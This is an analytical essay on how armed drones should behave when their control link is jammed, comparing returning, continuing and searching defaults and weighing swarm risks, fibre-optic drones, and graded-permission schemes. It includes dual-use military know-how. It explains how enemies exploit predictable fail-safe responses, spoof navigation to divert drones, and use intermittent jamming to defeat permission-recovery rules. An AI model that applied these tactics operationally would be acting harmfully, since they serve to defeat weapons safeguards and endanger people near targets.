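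The clearest account of drones following a stored response comes from The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" says that some Russian drones already fly on when jammed, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. His unit jams a drone until it turns back, stops jamming so that it comes forward again, and can repeat this to keep the drone in one area until it runs out of fuel. The attack on hovering drones that Behzadan warns about also requires a gun or a net, but here the jammer is enough. The account comes from one officer and includes no figures.

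### How an enemy learns the default

The officer's unit seems to have learned how jammed drones respond by watching them. Watching requires no access to the drone or its software, and an army that sends many drones with the same fail-safe setting gives its enemy many chances to observe the response.

Manuals, experiments and published source code can also reveal a commercial drone's fail-safe behaviour. The manuals for the two DJI drones and the Bebop explained what happens when the remote control fails but not when GPS fails, so Noh and colleagues found that out by experiment. Their first attempt on the Phantom 4 did not produce the expected recovery, because the drone was also using Russian navigation satellites. The Solo's published source code gave them the exact conditions that trigger its fail-safe. They also note that commercial detection systems can identify an approaching drone's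 make and model, so a defender who has already tested the common models can look up the likely response.

Captured drones are another source of information. Istek, who leads electronic warfare in a Ukrainian brigade, told Ukrainska Pravda that after being hit by a drone they could not jam, his soldiers examine its chip. One chip supported frequencies from 300 to 1,100 megahertz, including some that the Russians were not yet using, so the unit can order suitable jammers in advance. Istek was talking about frequencies, but a captured autopilot might also reveal its lost-link setting, if the memory survives and the enemy can read it. Knowledge of that setting goes out of date more easily than knowledge of the chip's frequency range, since the owner can change the setting before the next flight.

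### How a returning drone can reveal its launch site

StrategyPage's *Winning* reports that some drones return to their launch point when jammed. This may show the enemy where the crew is. The quadcopter in the earlier example would spend several minutes flying home, usually in a fairly straight line, and an enemy with radar or its own drone could follow it. A drone that comes down on the way may still have its home point's coordinates in memory.

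This risk follows from how the return function works, and it's unclear how often either army in Ukraine exploits it. Crews can reduce it by storing a home point away from their own position. If that isn't practical, they have a reason to avoid "return" even if the choice doesn't affect how much the enemy jams. But landing or self-destruction would protect the crew's position just as well as continuing the attack, so the risk is only a weak reason to choose a fail-operational default.

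### Consumer, improvised and purpose-built drones

An enemy who only wants to stop an attack needs to know that the drone will not strike, but not whether it will hover, land, crash or fly to the wrong home. Capturing or redirecting a drone takes much more exact knowledge, as the Korean experiments showed. If the aim is only to stop the attack, both premises hold well for unmodified consumer drones, because their links are easy to disrupt and nobody designed their stored responses to continue an attack.

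Jamming can cut the link to improvised military drones in some sectors and months but not others, depending on which side last changed its frequencies. How these drones respond to losing the link is often easy to guess, but many fail because they can't fly without an operator, not because a designer chose caution. The argument that enemies can exploit fail-safe behaviour applies best to the better-equipped ones, which could navigate to the target but have instructions to turn back.

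For purpose-built military drones, public evidence doesn't establish that jamming reliably triggers the fail-safe or that an enemy can predict the response. Encrypted navigation and stronger links should make these drones harder to jam, and their owners can vary the response. But the response probably becomes harder to keep secret with use, because an enemy that jams many drones of the same type will see what they do. An army that relies on an unpredictable default would therefore have to keep changing it, while a stronger link protects the drone even if the enemy knows the default.

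## The risks of drones that keep attacking without contact

A designer who sets a drone to continue when jammed is betting that it will do more good than harm with nobody in control. The worked example used a 2 or 5 per cent chance of a wrongful attack, but the real chance depends heavily on what the drone is allowed to do alone. Finishing an attack on a marked target is much easier to justify than searching for a new one, because a person has at least looked at the marked target.

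### Finishing an attack on a marked target

Suppose the quadcopter's operator has marked the enemy gun from a kilometre away when a jammer cuts the link. Target lock steers the drone towards the gun, which it will reach in 50 seconds. In that time the gun crew may surrender, but a tracker that follows the gun's outline will not detect their raised hands. Civilians may arrive, since a person walking briskly covers about 75 metres in 50 seconds. Headquarters may withdraw the order because a ceasefire has begun or its own infantry have captured the gun, but it can't recall the drone. The tracker may also shift to another object, such as a lorry that drives in front of the gun.

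That last kind of error may have occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a Patriot air defence battery fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist. The interceptor hit a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, suggests that the interceptor may have switched on its seeker and tracked the nearby aircraft, though Army investigators could not explain why it hit the F-18.

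These dangers are smaller when less flight time remains. If the link fails 100 metres from the gun, the drone arrives in five seconds and the pedestrian covers seven or eight metres. A typical front-line jammer beside the gun would cut the drone off from its operator for the last 10 to 15 seconds of flight, but a long-range directional antenna could cut it off for minutes. The risk of letting a drone finish its attack without contact therefore varies greatly, depending partly on the enemy's equipment.

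An operator may also need to call off an attack when nothing on the ground has changed but the coordinates were wrong from the start. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates in Serbia where headquarters expected a mobile radar, and steered it using the camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the weapon was close enough for the crew to see what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer diverted it into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and nothing that could be positively identified as a radar. If a jammer had cut the link at 12 seconds, a weapon set to continue without contact would probably have hit the church.

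### Searching for a new target

A drone that searches for targets can make all of these errors, and it can also attack something that nobody has looked at. Scharre illustrates the difference with two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and a crew has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a one-way attack drone, can circle for more than two and a half hours and attack any radar it finds that fits its instructions. If both mistook friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find one and could search a much larger area.

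Someone who fires a HARM at a particular radar can consider what surrounds it, for instance whether it is in a town, but someone who launches a Harpy can only judge whether attacking radars in the area is acceptable in general.

The more objects a searching drone examines, the more likely it is to mistake one for a target. If a drone has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking any one piece of farm machinery for a gun, its chance of making at least one mistake while passing six machines is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6 per cent. If it searches ten times as long and passes 60, the chance is about 45 per cent, unless it finds a real gun first. To judge the risk, the drone's owner therefore needs to know both its error rate per object and how many objects it will examine, which depends on how long it flies and what is in the area.

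Some drones in use may already search in this way. CNA's *Russia’s new jet‑powered drones mark latest evolution in air war above Ukraine* reports a Russian military expert's claim that the Geran-5, a long-range drone Russia first used in August 2026, can identify and select targets by comparing its camera images with a digital map. The claim is unverified, and a drone that only navigates to a place its crew chose could also compare camera images with a map.

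### When a whole swarm loses contact

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. This depends on the warhead and the surroundings, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long it takes someone to notice the fault and intervene. An autonomous weapon can therefore be more dangerous than a human-controlled one even if it makes fewer mistakes, because each fault can lead to several attacks before anyone stops it.

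He adds that an army has to consider all its weapons of the same type together. Identical software tends to repeat the same mistake in the same situation, so thousands of drones with the same flaw might all mistake the same kind of tractor for a gun on the same morning. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do that, because people make different mistakes in the same situation.

A one-way drone can hit only one wrong target, so an army that launches such drones one at a time and watches the results can stop after the first mistake. But if it launches 100 together and the enemy jams them all at once, they all begin to act alone before anyone has seen a result. A radio kill switch would not help, since it works only while the radio link does, as Defense One pointed out.

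Suppose each of the 100 drones has a 2 per cent chance of a wrongful attack. If their errors are independent, the army can expect about two wrongful attacks, and the chance of ten or more is below one in 10,000. If the errors all come from one shared flaw, which conditions trigger on one day in 50, the swarm makes no wrongful attacks on 49 days and 100 on the other. Both swarms average two wrongful attacks, so the worked example would give them the same score because it counts only averages. A commander would probably prefer one to the other, especially if the 100 drones attacked the army's own troops.

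Real swarms would fall between these extremes, because drones that see different objects from different angles won't all fail together. Mixing drones that run different software would also help, but it would require more testing and complicate supply.

Scharre acknowledges that people don't prevent every error. Nine days before it hit the F-18, the Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado as a missile that attacks radars. The operator accepted the identification and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew. These incidents were 2 of the system's 11 engagements in the invasion. Scharre argues that the crews were still able to halt the system afterwards, whereas a Patriot that nobody could reach might have repeated the first error whenever similar conditions arose. The unreachable Patriot is hypothetical, but a jammed swarm would be in much the same position.

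Tests may not reveal the flaw. Scharre points out that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on a friendly aircraft is dangerous, because 60 Patriot batteries operated alongside 41,000 coalition flights and had possibly millions of chances to make the mistake. At that rate, a major campaign could bring hundreds of such shots. A drone that looks at vehicles throughout its flight would also have many chances to be wrong.

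### How well drones recognise targets

*Hands on the Trigger*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is an argument addressed to the US Congress, not a study of drones. It calls lost communications the strongest military reason to remove people from the decision to attack, because a drone that cannot act on its own may do nothing when it loses contact.

ARI warns that AI is most fragile where autonomy is most useful, because of the way models learn. Engineers wrote explicit rules for older systems such as the Patriot, and could usually trace an error afterwards. Modern recognition models learn from examples, and may give confident but wrong answers when an input is unlike those examples. ARI's main military example is Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in surveillance imagery. Its developers initially trained its image recognition on pictures of the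 Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use for monitoring refugee movements in Ukraine until they added satellite images from there. ARI also cites a demonstration in which a few strips of tape caused a recognition system to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

This evidence is second-hand, and none of it measures how often a jammed drone attacks the wrong object, so designers have no rate to use in their calculations. The Maven case concerned surveillance imagery that people then examined, and its developers could fix the fault with new pictures. The tape demonstration involved road signs. Still, these examples make it plausible that a targeting model would fail in an unfamiliar place or against an enemy who tries to mislead it.

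ARI's claim also combines several effects that need separate tests. Jamming the radio link does not affect the drone's camera, so the software should recognise a gun as well as it did before, but an operator can no longer catch its mistakes. Recognition may get worse if the drone also loses satellite navigation and searches the wrong area, or if the enemy has also put up camouflage and decoys. A convincing test would vary these conditions separately and count the false matches, including those an operator would have rejected.

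The group asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. An operator can't make that decision without a link to the drone, so without a waiver the proposal would in effect prohibit a drone from choosing a target while jammed. It would matter less for a drone finishing an attack that an operator had already approved.

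### How an enemy can exploit a drone that continues

A drone that always continues its attack after losing contact is also predictable, which is the weakness of fail-safe drones in the original argument. Scharre uses the term "behavioral hacking" for exploiting a weapon's predictable responses to make it do something its owner doesn't want, which an enemy can do without access to the weapon's software.

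Decoys work best against a drone that searches for targets. An operator who sees a wooden gun through the camera may notice that it casts an odd shadow or has no crew. If the enemy jams the link, the drone has to rely on its stored descriptions of targets and may waste its warhead on the decoy. Jamming can therefore still be worthwhile against a drone set to "continue", because the operator can no longer help it tell real targets from decoys. Decoys thus lower the drone's chance of hitting a real target without a link, which weakens the deterrent in the worked example.

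A drone that finishes attacks on marked targets is harder to fool with decoys, since a person has already chosen the target. But the enemy can choose when to jam. Once the link fails, the operator can't call off an attack on a gun, for example, even if its crew then leaves or civilians shelter beside it. The enemy might cause this deliberately, to make the attacker responsible for a scandal, or by accident, when soldiers switch on a jammer because they have just heard a drone.

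An enemy can also use false navigation signals. Ukraine does this with a defensive system called Lima, which makes receivers around Kyiv show their location as Peru. The manufacturer says that Lima diverted more than 10,000 Russian drones in the first three months of 2026, but TechRadar's *Ukraine's GPS spoofing weapon sends Russian drones toward Peru* reports that the *New York Times* visited the system's operators and could not confirm the figures. A diverted drone that is still set to explode at its destination has to come down somewhere, so diverting it may only move the danger.

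### Stray drones in the Baltic states

In the closest known case of such exploitation, false signals seem to have sent Ukrainian drones into neighbouring countries. Ukraine repeatedly attacked Russian oil ports near St Petersburg in spring 2026, and some of its drones came down in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station on 25 March, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). Estonia's military commander was fairly confident that it carried explosives. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace after being diverted* (2026) reports that another drone struck an empty oil tank in the Latvian city of Rezekne in May, and that Latvia's prime minister resigned within a week.

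The incidents have continued. Sytas and Golubkova report that at least four drones entered Baltic airspace during one night of Ukrainian attacks in November (*Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

Officials mostly blame Russian electronic warfare for Ukrainian drones straying into NATO countries. Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025, according to Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026). It is less clear whether Russia sends the drones there deliberately. Ukraine's foreign ministry says it has intelligence that Russia does, but has not published it. An adviser to Lithuania's president said only that this was possible. Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) also quotes a senior Swedish military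 source saying Ukraine flies its drones close to the border because Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory. Ukraine denies this.

The drones may have been diverted accidentally by Russia's efforts to protect its ports. Some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and Military Times notes that small navigation errors can grow over such distances. The reverse has also happened. In September a NATO jet shot down a drone over Lithuania that the country's president said was probably Russian and had left its course because of Ukrainian electronic warfare, according to The Moscow Times' *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine had no obvious reason to send a Russian drone into a country that supports it, so accidental diversion is at least believable in the other cases.

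Russia benefits from a diverted drone whether or not it chose where the drone would go. Its port escapes the attack, and Ukraine has to apologise to a friendly country, as it did in October after a stray drone damaged a moving car in Lithuania. However, few drones have strayed compared with the hundreds of long-range drones that KAS, a German political foundation, says Ukraine has launched towards north-western Russia. Reuters reported in May that most of the strays had caused no damage.

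A different lost-link setting probably would not have prevented these incidents, since false signals may not trigger a fail-safe and can also mislead a returning drone. To avoid the explosions, the drones would have had to detect that their position data was unreliable and disarm their warheads. The Baltic incidents are therefore evidence about the danger of flying armed drones by satellite navigation, not about decoys or the timing of jamming.

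### Missiles, aborted attacks and live warheads

Defenders of fail-operational drones can reply that armies have long used weapons that nobody can call back. HARM missiles, torpedoes and artillery shells need no link after launch. If an army fires missiles that fly alone for several minutes, it would be odd to require its drones to abandon an attack because the link failed 50 seconds from the target. The drone attack may even involve more care, since the operator saw the target through a camera.

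Scharre largely accepts that drones may keep attacking without contact if people have approved the targets. His "fail-safe" category includes drones that attack only such targets after losing contact, which he compares to homing missiles and cruise missiles. These drones are also fail-operational, because they continue the attack. His middle category, "fail-dangerous", covers drones that may use limited force to defend themselves. He reserves "fail-deadly" for drones that may also attack new targets.

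The comparison holds only if the drone's crew treats its approval as final. People who fire a HARM know that they can't check the target again after launch. A drone crew may launch at a doubtful target because it expects to check the picture on the way, as the F-15E crew did over Serbia. If jamming then prevents that check, the drone carries out a decision that its crew never meant to be final. The Harpy is the best precedent for a drone that searches for targets, but it looks for radar signals, which a tractor doesn't emit, and that is easier than telling guns from tractors with a camera.

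Aborting an attack can also lead to deaths. If the gun is shelling a town, every drone that turns back gives it more time to fire. The attacker might also use artillery instead, which could endanger more people near the gun. Scharre concedes in a footnote that a fail-deadly setting may sometimes carry less overall risk to an army's own forces. He also accepts that a country fighting for its survival may reasonably take greater risks. These are good reasons for a drone to finish attacking a gun that an operator has marked, but weaker reasons for it to search for one, because searching saves lives only if the drone finds the right gun, and the people near a wrong target have not agreed to the risk.

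Some evidence suggests that continuing to attack without contact has military benefits. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports a Ukrainian adviser's view that jamming over Kyiv stops Shaheds that depend on GPS or radio, while autonomous ones still hit the city. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russia has given its Geran drones stored images of the terrain to navigate by, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals. Both reports suggest that drones get through more often when they can operate without outside signals. Neither shows that the drones hit their intended targets, and hitting somewhere in a large city requires little accuracy.

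Finally, a drone that breaks off its attack can still kill whoever is underneath or finds it if it comes down with a live warhead. Lithuania's defence minister gave Reuters this reason for alarm about the stray Ukrainian drones, some of which carried explosives. The danger is a reason not to let an armed drone land or run out of battery. But it isn't a reason to continue the attack instead of disarming or self-destructing, provided that the mechanism works and the drone isn't above people at the time. Even a disarmed drone can injure someone when it falls, though it will do much less harm than one that explodes.

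## Ways to keep a jammed drone useful without letting it choose targets

A designer can discourage jamming without letting the drone attack on its own. The argument for fail-operational drones needs all of its first four premises, so it fails if the link is hard to cut, the response is hard to guess, the jammed drone is still useful, or jamming is expensive. Engineers have ideas for achieving each of these conditions, and armies already use some of them.

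Whether a person can still approve the attack depends largely on where the jammer is. If it is along the route, the drone can cross or avoid the jammed area and get approval on the far side. If it is beside the target, the drone is out of contact where it has to strike.

### Stronger radio links

In the earlier example, the quadcopter is one kilometre from the jammer and five from its crew. Radio signals in open air weaken with the square of the distance, so if both transmitters are equally powerful, the jammer's signal reaches the drone 25 times as strong as the crew's. A second drone circling a kilometre behind the first could relay the crew's commands and remove that disadvantage. But the jamming would reach this second drone four times as strong as the crew's signal, so it would still need a better antenna or another relay behind it.

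Kallenborn and Plichta (2024), in *Breaking the Shield*, survey 11 types of countermeasure to drone defences. For the command link, they suggest relay drones, more transmitter power, rapid switching between frequencies, and 5G mobile technology. All of these undermine premise 1. They also add weight, reduce payload and range, and, most importantly, make the drone more expensive, when much of its military value comes from being cheap.

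The enemy can respond with more powerful jammers that cover more frequencies, but the link doesn't have to survive every time. As the worked example showed, the enemy has no reason to jam drones set to "return" once half of the links survive, or three-quarters if one jammer covers two drones.

### Fibre-optic cable

The surest way to protect a drone's control link from jamming is to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a glass cable thinner than fishing line behind it, which carries the commands and camera picture where jammers can't disrupt them. Russia first used such drones on a large scale in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops who had crossed into its Kursk region and depended on a single supply route. According to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, the drones helped make the Ukrainian position unsustainable.

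Ukraine has since approved more than 80 designs of its own. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that cable drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The figure covers only one service, but it suggests that an army can respond to heavy jamming by keeping operators connected to their drones instead of making the drones autonomous.

Dekoder's *Glasfaser-Drohne* (2026) explains that the drone has to carry the cable on a spool, which limits its range and payload. El HuffPost's *Los expertos militares ucranianos coinciden* reports that spools of up to 40 kilometres slow the drone down and sometimes let it carry only a fairly light load. Julian Röpcke, a military analyst at the German newspaper *Bild*, told the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, in *Они очень маленькие*, that cables are typically 10 to 30 kilometres long, though he had seen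 Ukrainian officers claim 65 for some Russian drones. Even 65 kilometres is far too short for the flights of up to 1,000 kilometres that Ukraine's long-range drones have made. A cable can also snag and break.

Even a fragile cable may be worth using. Suppose it breaks on three flights in ten, and the drone then comes home. In the worked example, the attacker expects 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 from each cable drone, compared with 1.7 from a jammed radio drone set to "return". If a smaller warhead made each hit worth 6 instead of 10, the attacker would expect about 3.7 from each cable drone. That is still slightly more than the value of a "continue" drone when the enemy jammed everything and wrongful attacks were rare. The cable drone also makes no unsupervised attacks.

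An enemy facing cable drones has to stop them physically. Ukrainian troops use nets and tunnels, but Russian crews send one drone to tear a hole in a net and a second to fly through it, according to 24 Канал. More than ten Ukrainian units have an automatic gun turret that tracks incoming drones and fires after an operator presses a button, as Forsal.pl reports in *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym*. Ukraine has also fielded a fence-like device that snags and cuts the cables, according to Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'*.

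A drone whose cable snaps loses contact as completely as a jammed one, so its designer still has to choose a lost-link behaviour. But the enemy has much less opportunity to exploit that behaviour, because a fence works only where a cable crosses it, while a jammer can affect every radio drone within range. Russia, too, seems to think cable control is worth its drawbacks. In November the radio specialist Beskrestnov reported that Russia was making more use of a cable-controlled version of the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, that flies at 50 metres and is hard to detect, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

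### Crossing, avoiding or waiting out a jammed area

A drone that still uses a radio link can avoid premise 3 if it stays useful after losing contact. A typical front-line jammer covers a circle 400 to 600 metres wide, which the quadcopter crosses in 20 to 30 seconds. Dead reckoning works for about that long, so even a drone that has also lost satellite navigation might reach the far side and regain contact. This requires permission to keep flying but not to attack.

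A drone needs better navigation to operate over a wider area. It can compare its camera picture with satellite images stored before takeoff, and Kallenborn and Plichta expect such methods to make jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation less useful. They also suggest combining several satellite systems with inertial sensors. A false position from one source would then differ sharply from the others, and the drone could stop relying on that source.

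Camera navigation adds equipment to the drone, and somebody has to keep the stored images up to date. It also works badly over snow or water. The enemy can block the camera's view with smoke. They can also move the jammer to the target, so that even if the drone gets there accurately, the operator still has no video.

Rerouting has the same limit. Flying round the edge of a jammed circle one kilometre in radius, rather than through the middle, adds about 1.1 kilometres, or just under a minute for the quadcopter. That short delay may be acceptable if the jammer is on the way, or if it uses a directional antenna that points elsewhere. If the jammer is beside the gun and transmits in all directions, every route to the gun ends in the jammed area.

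Holding is useful when the interference is likely to stop. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026) describes an unarmed civilian drone that depends on up-to-date information about its carrier vehicle. During a brief interruption, the drone predicts the missing information and carries on. After a prolonged one, it aborts in a controlled way. The team tested packet loss and delay in simulation and flew the complete system outdoors, but neither test involved an adversary. Ancel (2024) describes a NASA framework that goes further by tracking risks such as lost navigation and a lost command link, then choosing among contingency manoeuvres with or without a pilot's intervention.

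A waiting drone uses up its battery and is easier to shoot. The Ukrainian officer "Secret" already exploits similar behaviour by switching his jammer on and off until a Russian drone runs out of fuel. But a quadcopter that can wait ten minutes forces the enemy to transmit for ten minutes, and a transmitter is easier to find the longer it runs.

### Corbett's commander's intent for machines

Matthew Corbett proposed in 2025 that drones carry a machine-readable version of what the US Army calls commander's intent, so they can keep doing useful work when jammed. Armies already use this method for soldiers who lose contact with headquarters. A commander tells subordinates in advance what the end result should be and which key tasks they must perform, and they work out the details when the original plan no longer fits. Corbett thinks key tasks are the easiest part to translate for drones because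 they are discrete and well defined. The crew could also load information such as the positions of friendly units before launch.

He illustrates this in his Modern War Institute article with an imaginary ground unit that has to find enemy equipment for its artillery. The unit has a list of targets ranked by importance and a set of areas where they might be. Jamming cuts off its drones soon after launch, so they switch to their key tasks and visit the areas in turn. If GPS fails too, they navigate by inertial sensors and mapping their surroundings as they fly.

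When a drone's software recognises an object on the list, the drone calculates the object's coordinates. It then heads for the place where it lost contact and continues towards its operator until the link returns. It reports to the operator, who gives it the same task again or a new one.

Corbett's drones may carry weapons, but in his scenario they don't use them. The method can still cause harm, because the coordinates are likely to lead to artillery fire. If the software mistakes a tractor for a gun and the operator trusts it, somebody may shell a farm. A person could check the target if the drone also brought back a picture, although Corbett doesn't require this. The error in the coordinates will also be at least roughly as large as the error in the drone's estimate of its own position, so poor navigation would waste shells or endanger people nearby.

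The main difficulty is development. Corbett writes that the necessary techniques exist separately, but no military drone combines them. He found little military work on turning written intent into tasks, and no research that combines navigation without GPS and target recognition. The enemy can respond by using decoys or by moving the real equipment before the drone regains contact.

DARPA had already tested a more aggressive version of the idea in its CODE programme. In the 2018 trials, up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft received objectives from a human commander and then lost communications and GPS. They still found and engaged planned targets and unexpected ones, according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018). The air defences were simulated, and the aircraft were stand-ins for strike drones.

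In the final demonstration, six Tigershark drones flew four runs in Arizona together with up to 14 virtual aircraft. According to DARPA (2019), a drone that lost contact would previously have reverted to its last programmed mission, whereas CODE lets a team share information and adapt. The trials are good evidence that drones can cooperate and navigate without contact, at least at the Tigersharks' speed, about a tenth that of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. They are weaker evidence for Corbett's restrained version. The drones in 2018 could engage new targets in the simulation, so their success doesn't show how much they would have achieved by scouting alone. DARPA's announcements also give no error rates.

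### Making jamming dangerous

Premise 4 is that jamming is cheaper than shooting, but a jammer reveals its position whenever it transmits. If the attacker can destroy jammers, the enemy has to include the risk of losing one in the cost of jamming. Suppose the enemy in the worked example values its jammer at 40, as much as four hits. Jamming a drone set to "return" saves 7.2 and costs 4 to run, so the enemy stops jamming once each attempt carries more than an 8 per cent risk of losing the jammer. If each attempt jams two such drones at once, that threshold rises to 26 per cent.

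Kallenborn and Plichta suggest arming drones with missiles that home in on a defence's transmissions, or sending cheap decoy drones so that hidden defences switch on and reveal themselves. They point out that existing missiles may need changes to recognise the frequencies that drone defences use, and in 2024 they found no public sign of research on this. Swope reported that Ukraine already appears to attack Russian jammers in this way.

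The method works best against large jammers. Capable electronic warfare systems often cost a few million dollars, and their signals make them relatively easy to find. The US Air Force paid about $30,000 each for hand-held jammers in 2017, and Kallenborn and Plichta think locating a soldier carrying one would be extraordinarily difficult. A small jammer that protects a single gun may therefore be too cheap and too well hidden to be worth hunting.

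An enemy can also switch its transmitters off quickly, spread them out or set up decoys. And a weapon that homes in on signals may end up choosing its own target. It resembles the HARM missile if a person launches it at a known jammer, but is closer to the Harpy if it circles until anything transmits on the right frequency. Small drones usually share their frequencies with Wi-Fi, so a circling weapon could home in on Wi-Fi equipment instead of a jammer.

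### Responses that an enemy cannot predict

Premise 2 fails if the enemy cannot predict what a jammed drone will do. The owner could change the settings before each flight, or let every drone choose at random between returning, waiting, taking a detour and scouting. None of Kallenborn and Plichta's 11 countermeasures involves varying what a drone does when it loses its link.

Returning, waiting, taking a detour and scouting all protect the gun, so mixing them doesn't deter jamming. In the worked example, deterring it required more than about 71 per cent of the drones to continue their attacks.

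Varying how a drone responds to jamming helps against enemies who want to do more than stop the attack. A drone that sometimes waits and sometimes leaves is harder to trap, and one that takes different routes home is harder to follow to its crew. Variation can also force the enemy to jam for longer. If jammed drones wait for a random time between one and ten minutes before they try again, they wait five and a half minutes on average, but an enemy who wants to be safe has to jam for all ten.

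The uncertainty also affects the attacker's own side. Air traffic controllers want lost drones to be predictable, and soldiers who see a drone coming towards them need to know whether it's theirs. Testers would also have to check every response. The enemy can still watch the drones and learn how often each response occurs, but can't tell what the next drone will do.

### Oktenli's graded permissions

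In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, examines a weapon's permission to attack. Any autonomous weapon has a set of actions that its software may take without new human input. Most discussion concerns when a weapon should lose such a permission, but Oktenli asks what has to happen before it gets the permission back. He argues that a weapon should lose permissions immediately and regain them slowly.

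Before the mission, people define the conditions that must hold for each type of action, such as navigating, tracking a target or attacking it. These might concern sensor health, the target's identity, the age of the information, the distance from protected sites, or whether an operator is available. Lawyers and commanders can review the conditions before anyone uses the weapon.

When a mandatory condition fails, the weapon loses the permission at once. It regains permission only after good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given new approval, or some combination of these. Oktenli doesn't want one waiting time for all weapons, because a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different rule from a one-way attack drone near civilians.

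A recovered permission also depends on the evidence used to grant it, so it lapses if the target track, the navigation data or the software version changes before the weapon fires. This would stop a drone approved to attack one vehicle from attacking another that its tracker has drifted onto.

Finally, testers should attack the recovery process, recording the weapon's permissions throughout the interference to check whether any are restored too early.

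Slow recovery is meant to prevent what Oktenli calls permission flapping, in which a weapon keeps gaining and losing a permission because its evidence hovers around a threshold. A thermostat avoids the same problem by switching the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, so that a small change around 19 does nothing. Oktenli adds that an enemy could cause flapping on purpose with intermittent interference. Intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming. If a single good reading restores full permission, the enemy gains some influence over when the weapon may fire.

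The last part of the proposal is a minimum set of useful functions that a drone keeps after losing contact. A drone that may no longer attack might still navigate, observe, follow a target, change position, pass on data or go to an assigned place. In another Modern War Institute article, Oktenli separates actions by their consequences. A system could collect sensor data or reposition by itself, but a person would have to approve a strike that risks irreversible harm. If approval didn't arrive within a set time, the system would abort. Under a related rule in US policy, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits should stop or seek further operator input.

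### A link that drops, flickers and returns

Oktenli gives numerical thresholds in his design for a small test rover, though not in his article. *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* describes four levels of permission, from full autonomy to motors off. A trust score between 0 and 1 summarises how closely the rover's sensors agree. The rover drops a level when the score falls below 0.6 and can rise again only when it exceeds 0.8. It must also spend a minimum time at each level before rising, and it cannot change level more than twice in any ten seconds.

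This example applies these thresholds to the quadcopter's link, with an invented waiting time of ten seconds. The operator approves the gun as a target. Five seconds later, when the drone has 900 metres to go, jamming begins and it stops and waits with its camera on the gun. The simpler rule in the fourth column allows an attack whenever the score is above 0.6.

| Seconds | Link | Score | Attack allowed, simple rule | Attack allowed, slow recovery |
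|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | working | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| 5–12 | jammed | 0.3 | no | no |
| 12–14 | weak | 0.7 | yes | no, score below 0.8 |
| 14–20 | jammed | 0.3 | no | no |
| 20–23 | clear | 0.9 | yes | no, clear for only 3 seconds |
| 23–40 | jammed | 0.3 | no | no |
| 40–50 | clear | 0.9 | yes | no, still waiting |
| after 50 | clear | 0.9 | yes | yes, if the operator approves again |

Suppose a farmer's lorry stops beside the gun after ten seconds. Under the simple rule, the old approval becomes valid again at 12 seconds, before the operator has seen the lorry. Two seconds are enough for the drone to begin its attack, and if it has a target lock, it may continue through the next burst of jamming. Under slow recovery, the operator can look at the picture and refuse from 40 seconds onwards.

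The drone also changes its permission six times under the simple rule and only twice under slow recovery. Under the simple rule, an enemy who controls the jammer could choose when to revive an old approval, such as when the drone has a decoy in view.

Slow recovery gives the enemy a different opportunity, which Oktenli doesn't discuss. If the link has to stay clear for ten seconds before the drone regains its permission, a one-second burst of jamming every ten seconds is enough to prevent that indefinitely. Transmitting for a tenth of the time costs less and makes the jammer harder to locate, including for weapons that home in on its signal. With a 30-second wait, the enemy would need to transmit only a thirtieth of the time. A longer wait therefore protects people near the target better but also makes it cheaper for the enemy to stop the strike.

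Instead of waiting, a drone could regain its permission as soon as an operator has checked the target and given new approval. But the quadcopter needs 45 seconds to fly the last 900 metres. If the next burst of jamming cancels the approval, the drone has to stop again on the way.

### Whether the enemy still gets a sanctuary

Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy who knows that interference narrows a weapon's permissions will jam continuously and create a sanctuary. He replies that the enemy already attacks communications, navigation and sensors, and that giving the weapon full permissions doesn't overcome this, because it would still be acting on bad evidence. He thinks the better answer is the useful minimum, where the weapon loses only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed.

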